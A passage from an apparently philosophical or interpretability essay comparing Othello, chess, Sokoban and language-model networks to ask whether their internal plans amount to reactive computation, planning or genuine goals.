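| Othello | predicting the next move in random games | all moves so far | none beyond the input |
| Chess | matching the results of an earlier system's search | one position | none |
| Sokoban | solving puzzles | the board | yes |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | predicting the next word, then further training | all text so far | none beyond the input |

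Only the Sokoban player is not reactive in the strict sense. When it stands still, its input stays the same but its state changes, as an active machine's does. The language model uses activity from the line break when it writes the rest of the line, but it could recompute all of that activity from the text. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of plans in a Sokoban player without recurrent memory, which suggests that planning does not require memory and that a reactive machine can plan afresh at every step.

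It is harder to say whether an internal plan shows a goal. The Othello network has a detailed record of the board, but it was trained on games of random moves, in which no player was trying to win. The Sokoban player was rewarded according to where its actions led, and interventions show that its plans guide those actions. Butlin's historical account and the mechanistic account, which relies on evidence of internal search, both support saying that the Sokoban player has a goal.

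Butlin's account and the mechanistic account differ on whether the chess network has a goal of its own. Like the supervised copy of the Q-learner, the network learned by imitation, copying moves that an earlier system had found by searching. On Butlin's account, it would therefore have no goal of its own. But it seems to have learned some of the search as well as the moves, perhaps because a good planner's moves are hard to predict without looking ahead. On the mechanistic account, a copy can acquire a goal this way, but only if it compares lines of play rather than just foreseeing one.

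The rhymes are the most ambiguous case, because a language model may look ahead only to predict. Writers often choose a rhyme before they write the line, so a good model should predict "rabbit" early and make "like a" more likely. The model would be steering if it produced the earlier words because they made its rhyme easier to reach, and did so more often than the writers it learned from. Lindsey and colleagues' interventions do not distinguish these possibilities, because changing the predicted rhyme would change the earlier words in either case. Researchers could run the same experiments on one model before and after training with reward, and check whether the plan comes to influence the earlier words more than accurate prediction requires.
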